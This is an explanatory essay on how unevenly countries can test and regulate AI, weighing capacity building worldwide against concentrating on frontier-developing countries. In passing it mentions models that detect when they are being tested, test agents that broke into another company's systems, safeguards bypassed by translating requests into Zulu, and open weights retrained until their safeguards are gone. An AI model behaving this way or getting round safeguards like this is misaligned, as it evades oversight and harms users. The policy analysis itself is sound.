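# The gap in AI safety capability between countries, and whether closing it reduces global risk

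## What AI safety capability is and how unevenly countries have it

AI safety capability is a country's ability to test AI systems, to set and enforce rules for them, and to detect and handle incidents in which they cause harm. Countries differ widely in this ability, and only a few governments employ specialists who test the most powerful models. Some people who work on AI governance hold that weak capability in any country endangers people everywhere, because AI systems, and the harms people do with them, cross borders easily. Others would focus on the handful of countries where companies build the most powerful systems. Still others want every country to have the capability so that it can protect its people on its own terms.

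People confuse two aims in this argument, local protection and global risk reduction. Local protection means that fewer people in a country are harmed by the AI used there. Global risk reduction means less danger for people everywhere, including in countries that paid nothing towards it. If the two are connected, it is through spillover, which is harm or risk that arises in or passes through one country and affects others. A programme that teaches a government to check its own hospital software provides local protection but may not reduce global risk.

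AI has spread much faster than earlier technologies. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, whereas middle-income countries generated half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch. Oversight has not kept up, especially in lower-resourced states, meaning countries with little money, specialist staff or computing power to do it. (Writers often use "Global South" or "Global Majority" instead, but those terms cover more countries, including some with sizeable AI industries.) The usual proposed remedy is capacity building, which means outside or shared support intended to leave a country with lasting skills, institutions, equipment or data.

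The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives a recent official account of the gap. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 with 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. UN News (2026) describes their job as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance, and plans its next annual report for the second dialogue, in May 2027. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

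### Models, weights and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that one system can do many kinds of task, such as translating, writing software and answering medical questions. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, and they sell many of the best as closed services, where customers send text to the company's servers and get an answer back. Outsiders know less and less about these models. *Research and Development*, a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest systems.

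An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A government that runs one on its own machines keeps sensitive data in the country, and the developer cannot cut off its access. But the panel points out that the developer loses control over misuse. Outsiders can retrain a downloaded model until its safeguards are gone, and the developer can neither see nor stop this.

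An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The cheaper kind uses a fixed list of questions and a marking scheme. The more expensive kind puts the system to work in a mock environment, such as a simulated company network, while evaluators watch what it does. Both can give misleading results. A model's training data may have included the test questions and their answers. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government-backed body that runs such tests and advises on the risks.

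### What a ministry needs to check one chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry wants to use a foreign company's chatbot on its telephone hotline. Many callers speak Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Tigrinya is a low-resource language, meaning that little machine-readable text exists for training and testing AI. To determine whether the chatbot is safe, and to act on what it finds, the ministry needs specialist staff, local data and test sets, access to the model, computing power, legal authority and some form of incident response.

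A country first needs staff who can turn "safe" into something testable. They have to decide which answers would be dangerous, such as a missed stroke or a wrong dose for a child, and what rate of them is too high. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. INESIA recommends that they start from the decision their work will inform, ask which results would change it, run light tests, and investigate further only where those tests find something.

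Light tests can't rule out rare failures, though. If evaluators put 300 typical questions to the chatbot and find no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as one in a hundred. (With zero failures in *n* trials, the upper limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.) At that rate, a hotline with 1,000 calls a day would have ten bad calls daily. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them, and someone who knows both medicine and Tigrinya would have to read each answer.

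The ministry also needs test questions, and an English exam is not enough. The panel cites errors in Tigrinya machine translation that changed smallpox to syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" to "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in English. The ministry therefore needs real questions from its own callers, with names removed and answers checked by local clinicians, and it needs to keep them off the internet so that no later model trains on them. Published research offers little to borrow, since the World Bank estimates that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

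The rest of the system needs testing too. A call involves speech recognition, perhaps a translation step, the model, and a nurse who takes over when the software can't handle the call, and any of these can fail. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has written guidance on testing whole systems, which AISI includes in the same collection. It recommends testing the system as users will encounter it, in realistic environments and with representative data.

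How thoroughly evaluators can test a model depends on their access to it. With a closed model, they can usually only send questions and read answers. Some newer methods examine a model's internal activity, for instance by training a small program on it to estimate whether the model is being honest, but outsiders can use these methods on a closed model only if the developer gives them access. The developer may also change the model soon after the test, in which case the results apply only to the old version. An open-weight model avoids both problems because the ministry can inspect its own copy and keep it unchanged, but the ministry then has to maintain that copy.

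Computing power is a smaller obstacle here than in training frontier models. Querying a closed model takes an internet connection and a budget. Running an open-weight one takes a server with specialised chips, which a ministry can buy or rent. By contrast, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer known in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion.

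If a model does badly in tests, or its developer declines to share its own test results, a ministry or regulator needs legal authority to demand documents, set conditions and shut the service down. Even governments that regularly test AI have less of this authority than one might assume. Developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. The European Union is going further and will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

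Someone also has to respond when something goes wrong, such as when a parent follows the chatbot's bad advice about a fever or a thief steals the callers' records. They have to notice the problem, take the chatbot offline, find out how many other calls were affected, and warn the company and anyone else who uses the product. Computer security teams are used to dealing with theft but not with bad medical advice, which may never come to light unless the ministry keeps transcripts and has people read a sample of them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain public databases of AI incidents, but these can only include incidents that somebody noticed.

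Everything in this case serves local protection: the people whom the ministry keeps from harm are its own callers.

### Government testing bodies and their network

Governments began organised testing of advanced AI only in 2023. The UK announced its AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, around the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other governments followed, and in November 2024, according to AISI, they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

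These bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took on the role of coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

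As of July 2026, AISI lists ten members of the network: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member, though it builds more leading models than any country except the United States. India and all of Latin America are also absent, and Kenya is the only African member.

The network agrees on methods but has no power to inspect anyone. Its first guidance document, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark, how to keep results comparable between evaluators, how to get a model's best performance, and what to log. The document is public, so the hotline ministry can read it. But each member works for its own government, so the members are not neutral advisers. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's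 discussions.

### What the best-known figures count

There is no direct measure of how many governments could do what the hotline ministry has to do. The figures people cite are proxies, and some of them change between the original source and the speeches that quote them.

Computing power is the most unevenly distributed. The panel reports that the United States hosts 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. These shares come from Pilz and colleagues, who searched public sources for AI supercomputers and found about 500 for the years 2019 to early 2025. They estimate that these systems make up only 10 to 20% of world capacity, but think the split between countries is broadly right. The shares are based on where machines are located, though a data centre in Virginia may serve a customer in Nairobi through the cloud.

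A bigger problem with using these shares to measure safety capability is that they describe the power to build AI, and testing AI takes far less computing power. Pilz and colleagues list the UK, Germany and Japan as traditional supercomputing powers that now play a marginal role in AI supercomputers. Yet the UK runs one of the best-known testing institutes and coordinates the international network. A country with a small fraction of one percent of the world's AI chips might still evaluate a chatbot competently.

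The count of models has a similar bias, and the published figures differ. The panel, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those everywhere else 13. A summary of the same index by the United Nations University (UNU) lists 50 for the United States and 30 for China. The American lead is about 1.7 to 1 in both, so the discrepancy matters little for the comparison. "Notable" is a looser label than "frontier", so the number of countries whose companies have built a frontier model is smaller than either count would suggest.

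The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. Hardly any of these people work for a regulator, and nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of the specialists who do.

According to the panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The figure comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In slides on its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, UNCTAD groups countries by how many of seven international initiatives they belong to, and notes that G7 members largely drive these initiatives. The 118 appear to be the countries that belong to none, and they make up well over half the UN's membership. The figure is good evidence about who gets to write the rules but poor evidence about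 who can test AI systems, because a government can send diplomats to every meeting without employing any evaluators. It also predates the Geneva dialogue of July 2026, which the UN opened to all its member states.

UNCTAD also reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. That share is probably rising, as Stanford HAI sees particular momentum among lower-income economies. But many governments have published a strategy without hiring anyone to carry it out, so national capability indices that give credit for published strategies can overstate what a country is able to do.

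The most badly misquoted figure is the one on incident response teams. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Gill was citing the World Development Report, in which the World Bank wrote that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the main international association in the field.

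The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 500 are teams and the six are countries. A single rich country can have dozens of teams, since banks, universities and software companies run their own. The six also exclude any low-income country whose team never joined the association. There are only about two dozen low-income countries, so six is still a low share, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 500 suggests.

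A fairer comparison would count how many countries have a working team at all. In *Digital First Responders*, De Salins and Collett (2024) examine this by region and income group, and advise governments on what a national team costs and how to staff it. Many of these teams are young. The World Bank (2025) reports that it helped 64 countries lay the foundations of cyber resilience between 2014 and 2024, and that setting up or strengthening response teams was central to that work. In Ghana, it helped create the national team and a Cyber Security Authority, and people have since used their contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times.

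These teams deal with break-ins, ransomware and stolen data, and none of them are AI teams. In the hotline case, they would handle the theft of the callers' records but would have no particular reason to hear about the bad advice on fevers. There is no comparable count for AI incidents like the bad advice in any group of countries.

### Rich countries that cannot test frontier models

The panel concludes that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or to take a meaningful part in governing them, so the gap is not simply between rich countries and poor ones. It also concludes that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand how fast the technology is changing and to adapt their rules. These are expert judgements, and the panel does not say how many countries the first one covers. Membership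 of the network of testing bodies is consistent with them. Switzerland has no seat, although it has as good a supply of AI researchers per head as any country, while Kenya, which is far poorer, has one, though a seat does not prove that its evaluators could assess a frontier model thoroughly.

Even the governments with the most AI safety capability face limits that money does not remove. They can test only what companies agree to show them, the panel calls their testing methods underdeveloped, and the models may detect that they are being tested.

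There seem to be two gaps. The first is between the very few governments that can examine a frontier model and all the others, including most of Europe, and a country's income is a poor guide to which group it is in. The second is in everyday oversight, such as a computer security team, a regulator with some legal power, or a test set in the language people speak. Poorer countries have much less of this. The hotline ministry is mostly affected by the second gap. It could do a great deal for its callers without being able to tell whether the newest American or Chinese model would help someone build a weapon. A wealthy government may have good hospitals, courts and security teams and still have to take the developer's word on that question.

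## The case that stronger capability everywhere protects everyone

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, regards weak capability in any country as a danger to all countries. Global Issues reported that he told journalists on 20 November 2026 that models may come from only a couple of places, but "the risk can travel anywhere", and many countries are not equipped to handle it. Three days later, at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for solutions "as borderless as the risks we face", according to allAfrica (2026).

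Neither of them laid the argument out in steps. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. Companies in a few countries build AI systems that people in nearly every country use.
2. Some of the harms that begin in one country reach people in others.
3. Many states can neither detect such harms nor contain them.
4. Outside support would let those states do so.
5. Therefore, supporting those states lowers risk for everyone.

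Each of the first four statements is a factual claim that evidence could disprove. The fifth is supposed to follow from them, but it does so only if the harms that weak states fail to stop are the same ones that reach other countries. Speakers who warn of borderless risk rarely address this condition.

### Which way the harm travels

Hardly anyone disputes that a few countries build the AI that everyone uses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said this at an AI summit in India in February 2026 and added that the harms cross borders, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) gives Myanmar as an example of how fast foreign technology can arrive. The share of people there with internet access rose from less than one percent in 2011 to roughly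 44 percent in 2020. People used the new platforms to spread hate speech and disinformation, which worsened ethnic violence.

A local AI failure could spread across national boundaries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But this incident began at one of the best-resourced AI developers in the world, so it is poor evidence that the danger comes from countries with weak oversight.

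Gill's remark is about risk that spreads from the countries that build AI to those that don't. If Barbados gets better at spotting a faulty American model, Barbadians benefit. People elsewhere benefit only if harm also spreads outwards from countries with weak capability. That could happen if a fraud ring used AI-cloned voices to cheat people abroad from a country whose police could not trace it, or if hackers took over poorly secured computers in one country and attacked others from there.

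Abungu and colleagues write mostly about harm that reaches countries in the Global South. They describe six risks from AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years. Companies could bring offshored work home and automate it, which would take away these countries' advantage of cheap labour. Armed conflicts could become deadlier, and authoritarian governments could entrench themselves. People could face manipulation on a new scale, and local cultures could lose even more ground to foreign ones. Finally, nobody has a foolproof way to make the most advanced models act on good values, and they think this could lead to great loss of life or even human extinction.

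Five of the six would mainly harm people in the countries concerned, though wars and failing economies also affect neighbouring countries. The sixth could reach everyone, but a testing team in Kigali could not prevent it unless the developer listened. Abungu and colleagues therefore urge everyone who cares about people in the Global South to try to influence the development of highly capable AI. That advice makes sense whether or not better oversight in the Global South makes people elsewhere safer.

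### What support would have to change

There is good support for the claim that many states cannot detect or contain AI harm, though much of it is expert judgement. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN panel warned in its July report that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit systems they increasingly depend on. The panel also thinks many advanced economies cannot assess frontier models, so the problem may not be specific to poor countries.

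Detection and containment require different capabilities. A regulator with good test questions can discover that a foreign chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the chatbot is a closed service, the regulator can warn the public or order local companies to stop using it, but only the developer can repair it. If it is an open-weight model, copies may be running on thousands of machines that the regulator cannot reach. A programme that only pays for testers therefore does little for containment.

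The least certain claim is that outside support would give states these abilities. Gill himself has said that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, in a statement the United Nations published with the panel's July report. The same may be true of aid. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The number of centres doesn't show whether any government has caught a harmful system that it would otherwise have missed.

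*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) offers a more specific plan, written for the Africa AI Council, a new body initiated by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. The council would first gather existing African AI safety experts into a working group, which could also represent the council at international meetings. It would then create a permanent regional task force to check that AI models used on the continent meet its safety standards. National bodies would do more of the local testing as they matured. The plan starts regionally to save time, since published advice on building national AI governance allowed 12 to 24 months or longer. The plan is sensible, but it is only a proposal, and its main aim is to protect Africans.

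Even if all four factual claims hold, the benefit to the rest of the world could be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of all cross-border AI harm passes through the countries that receive support, that support lets them stop 30 percent of it, and that half of the offenders they stop start again elsewhere. Cross-border harm then falls by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 percent. If half of the harm passed through those countries and no offenders moved, it would fall by 15 percent. Nobody appears to have measured any of these quantities. The case for support is stronger if global safety is a weakest-link good, one whose level depends on the lowest contributor, because then a single unprotected country endangers all the others.

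### Earlier warning from more places

Some supporters want capability everywhere for a different reason. They think more watchers would notice trouble sooner. Guterres said in Bridgetown that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Sharing significant incidents is also one purpose of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, UN News reported when the dialogue was launched in 2025.

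Having more countries watch for faults helps most when they watch independently. If each has a 5 percent chance of noticing a given fault in a given month, and they watch independently, the chance that at least one notices is 40 percent with ten countries and 92 percent with fifty. The real gain is smaller because their work overlaps. Fifty teams that run the same English test set will mostly find what the first team found. A new country adds most when it can find faults the others can't, most obviously those that appear in a language the others don't test.

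Wiaterek and colleagues point out that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. Safeguards are still easier to bypass in some low-resource languages, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN innovation network's summary of a brief that the scientific panel published in November 2026.

People who speak no Zulu can exploit a weakness like this too, by using translation software to put a request into Zulu and turn the answer back into English. A South African team that found the hole and persuaded the developer to close it would also protect people in the United States and Japan. This is the best link between local capability and global risk reduction, because it holds even if no harm starts in a badly governed country.

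But a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A developer may ignore a small team with no legal power, and a government may prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. A university, or a developer that hired Zulu speakers, could also find the same flaw as a government team, and might do it more cheaply.

### Agreements that more states can carry out

A state that employs nobody who can test a model or investigate an incident cannot keep a promise to do either. Capacity building would let more states carry out the agreements they sign. It might also make them more willing to sign, because governments that understand the technology can help write the rules and don't have to rely on what a few powerful countries tell them about those rules.

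Guterres has made both points. Open Magazine's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation* reports that in February 2026 he warned that a patchwork of rules would "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides", and argued for agreement on how to test systems and measure risk. At Bridgetown he said the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world has a seat. By his count, 111 of the countries at July's dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

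Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke argues that scientific bodies can help bring about collective action when they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, but lose authority when they don't. Oweke cites climate change and biodiversity as evidence.

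Kenya is the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which is little representation for a continent of more than 50 countries. Wiaterek and colleagues object to Africa's exclusion from the network's discussions, where they expect members to learn about risks that nobody will volunteer to outsiders. "Exclusion" is too strong a word given Kenya's membership, but most African countries are still outside the network.

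Wide agreement reduces the risk from frontier models only if it changes what their developers do. If 150 states without frontier developers carried out a treaty perfectly and the United States and China ignored it, the most capable models would be about as dangerous as before. The treaty might still help against fraud and cybercrime, where the conduct of many states matters. Those 150 states are also customers of the developers. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica. Developers would have more reason to take such a condition seriously if the countries imposing it could check compliance.

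### More people working on safety

Building capability in more countries would also widen the pool of talent. Few people know how to evaluate an advanced AI model, and there is no reason to think that everyone who could learn lives near an AI company. Wiaterek and colleagues name three African research hubs that a regional task force could build on: Action Lab Africa, the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*, a speaker at the India summit described Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluations, and wanted a "wide ecosystem of third-party evaluators" comparable to accounting auditors. With free tools like Inspect, a student in Nairobi can learn to run the same kinds of test as a government institute in London.

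Where these researchers live matters little for global risk but a great deal for local protection. When their 2024 paper came out, Abungu was coordinating the ILINA Program while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, and Iradukunda, a former ILINA research fellow, was at Harvard. If people like them settle abroad permanently, the world still benefits from their work, but their home governments may not. Scholarships and remote jobs would also produce more safety researchers without giving any state the ability to test or regulate AI. The talent argument therefore supports training people more strongly than it supports building institutions in every country.

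### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. At that year's high-level week of the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. Organisers expected about 150 participants at the summit, but more than 250 came from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society, according to 谭 (2026) in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua. The organisers planned for calls to action and pledges rather than a negotiated outcome.

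Guterres's main proposal was a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Under it, countries would test AI systems in similar ways and agree on safeguards and standards. Developers would disclose basic information, and independent bodies would evaluate and oversee the most advanced models. Countries that could not do their part alone would get help.

Gill had told reporters beforehand that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. Guterres wanted member states to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will be in office when that deadline arrives.

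A voluntary framework is well suited to common terms and test methods, because countries can adopt them one at a time. Independent oversight of advanced models is harder, because the companies control the access it requires and a voluntary framework cannot oblige them to grant it.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In Xinhua's summary, it urges governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres told reporters that a call from Bridgetown also asked member states to begin discussing the risk management framework.

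"AI capacity" is a broader term than AI safety capability. A country could spend capacity funding on data centres or farming apps and be no better at testing AI afterwards. Participants proposed, for example, that governments, businesses and philanthropies provide a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most large AI models run. Testers may lack specialists or local data more than chips. *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the panel's November brief describes investment as scarcest in data and its governance, where it would have the highest reuse value. Money for local data could also pay for test sets. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

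Many of those present had reasons other than spillover. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and added that this had to be "a condition of the sale". Both are arguments for local protection. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which would mostly concern the countries that build them. A government could welcome everything in the Call without believing that weak oversight in one country endangers people in another.

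### What this view predicts

Supporters of all three views could welcome a new AI testing team in Ghana, but they would expect different results. If the spillover argument is right, harm should also fall in countries that received no support. For instance, banks abroad should see less AI-enabled fraud from Ghana, and total fraud should fall too, because otherwise it has only moved to a neighbouring country. Those who would focus on the countries that build frontier AI would expect little change in the gravest global risks. Those who want capability for local protection would expect less harm in Ghana, and their case would hold even if nothing changed elsewhere.

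The spillover argument also implies that a disproportionate share of cross-border incidents start in states with weak capability, pass through them, or last longer because of them. If most serious incidents start inside frontier developers, as the one at OpenAI did, the money would do more for global safety if it were spent there.

The early-warning argument is probably the easiest to check. If it is right, testers in newly supported countries will be the first to find some serious faults, and developers will then fix those faults for everyone. To check this, someone would have to record who found each fault, when the developer fixed it, and whether the fix reached users in other countries. If several years of support produced no such cases, advocates would have to rely much more on the other arguments.

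## The case for concentrating on the countries that build frontier AI

The source-control argument is that money and scarce experts should go first to the countries that build frontier AI. If a developer fixes a dangerous fault before releasing a model, nobody in Ghana or Barbados has to find it afterwards. The gravest AI risks, such as a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, depend on what a few companies train, how well they test and guard it, and whether they release it. Only a few governments have legal power over those companies.

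Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI with the arms industry in September 2026, the week after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre said "we" would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). But Norway could only step in against an arms company on its own soil, and the leading AI developers are in other countries.

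The more defensible argument for concentrating on the countries that build frontier models is that AI safety capability elsewhere reduces global risk, but by less per dollar than the same money would in those countries. A stronger version holds that capability elsewhere does nothing to reduce global risk. It fails if even one newly trained team gets a developer to fix a vulnerability like the one that let Zulu prompts bypass GPT-4's safeguards, and one quite likely will.

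### The Norwegian and Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The leaders' first demand is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, submit models to mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

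Kenya and South Africa signed the call, but the United States and China were not among the signatories at launch, so the leaders who signed have little direct power over most of the companies they address. They also ask governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, so their call is not an argument against wider capability. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne later said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call, though that summit also urged investment in the Global South. Governments can easily support both aims in a declaration that commits no money.

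The preference for the frontier shows in where attention and money go. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities. Teige notes in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026) that their declaration puts a particular obligation on the people who build the models.

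Researchers and funders had the same focus earlier. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, found that most work on governing catastrophic AI risk dealt with the United States, China and Europe. They cite a 2023 hiring round in which Open Philanthropy, then the field's leading grant-maker, preferred AI policy candidates who specialised in the US, the EU, the UK or China.

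### Scarce experts, slow institutions and closed models

One argument for concentrating on the countries that build frontier AI is that even their governments are short of technical staff. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says regulators cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry. It also says the £100 million over two years that the UK committed to its AI Safety Institute in 2023 is less than major private labs spend in a single week. The UK body is one of the best-funded public testing bodies, yet sending its evaluators abroad to train beginners could still leave the most dangerous models with less scrutiny.

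This objection applies only where two projects compete for the same people or money. A nurse who writes test questions in Tigrinya would not otherwise work for CAISI, the American testing body, and a development bank that declines to fund a regulator in Ethiopia will not give the money to London instead. Projects compete mainly for a small number of senior evaluators. Teaching takes time away from their testing, but the people they teach may later do far more testing than the evaluators could have done alone.

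Time is also short. Developers replace their best models within months, while new national institutions can take a year or two to build, so an institute planned today will open to test models that do not yet exist. The EU finalised its AI Act in 2024 after years of negotiation. Guterres said in Bridgetown that even established governments too often "are playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

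The strength of this objection depends on how soon the danger comes. If the worst could happen within two years, a new institute in a country without frontier developers will probably be too late to matter. Over a decade the objection is much weaker, because trained staff can work on later models, and a regulator with the legal power to order one chatbot offline can do the same to the next without a new law.

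The access objection is harder to answer, because training evaluators does not give them access to closed models. Even the leading testing bodies depend on what developers agree to show them, and a new institute in a small state would have even less leverage. For the gravest risks, the most useful checks happen before release, or even while the model is being trained. A team that gets a model on launch day can only help limit the damage. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but only after a release that cannot be undone.

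### When safety support serves other ends

Support for safety may also be dual-use, meaning that the recipient could use it for harm as well. A government could run mass surveillance on servers it received for safety evaluations. Someone who learns to bypass a model's safeguards in order to report the weakness could sell the method instead. Computing power and trained engineers might also help a country develop more capable AI, adding to the number of developers that others have to worry about.

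Abungu and colleagues want a larger role for Global South countries, but they provide some support for this last point. When discussing who could turn open models into riskier ones, they write that serious investment in more countries' AI capabilities could let those countries compete globally. The regional computing pools proposed at Bridgetown would be among the most dual-use kinds of support.

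But the danger depends heavily on the kind of help. Medical test questions in Tigrinya or a phone line for reporting AI incidents are of little use to an attacker. Donors can also offer computing time at a shared centre instead of handing over machines, and the centre can log what people run and refuse large training jobs. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments make users of state-funded supercomputers report large training runs, and that private operators check who their customers are. A government determined to spy on its citizens can often buy the equipment anyway, so withholding an evaluation server may do little to protect those citizens.

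Concentrating on the frontier carries a similar risk, because a government that can inspect every large training run has power over a technology that could entrench governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge that parts of their plan, including centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, could enable authoritarian abuse. They think the present course carries a far greater risk of such abuse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power.

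### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, take source control about as far as it can go. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations and adopt its own amendments without their consent.

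The draft would require a lot from states that do not lead in AI. Each party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, each party would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility open to continuous verification.

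States that stayed out would find it very hard to buy AI chips. If they pursued superintelligence, they could face sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues also want advanced chip development and supply chains to stay in a small group of countries, a step governments could take now.

A regional pool of the kind proposed at Bridgetown would almost certainly exceed 16 chips. Parties to the treaty could still have one, because the draft presumes approval for chip sales between them, but inspectors would monitor its use. The plan therefore restricts who can build frontier AI while still letting other countries use existing AI.

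Estimates by Scher and colleagues also undermine the strong version of the source-control argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two powers without global enforcement would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. So every country must be able to find the chips on its territory.

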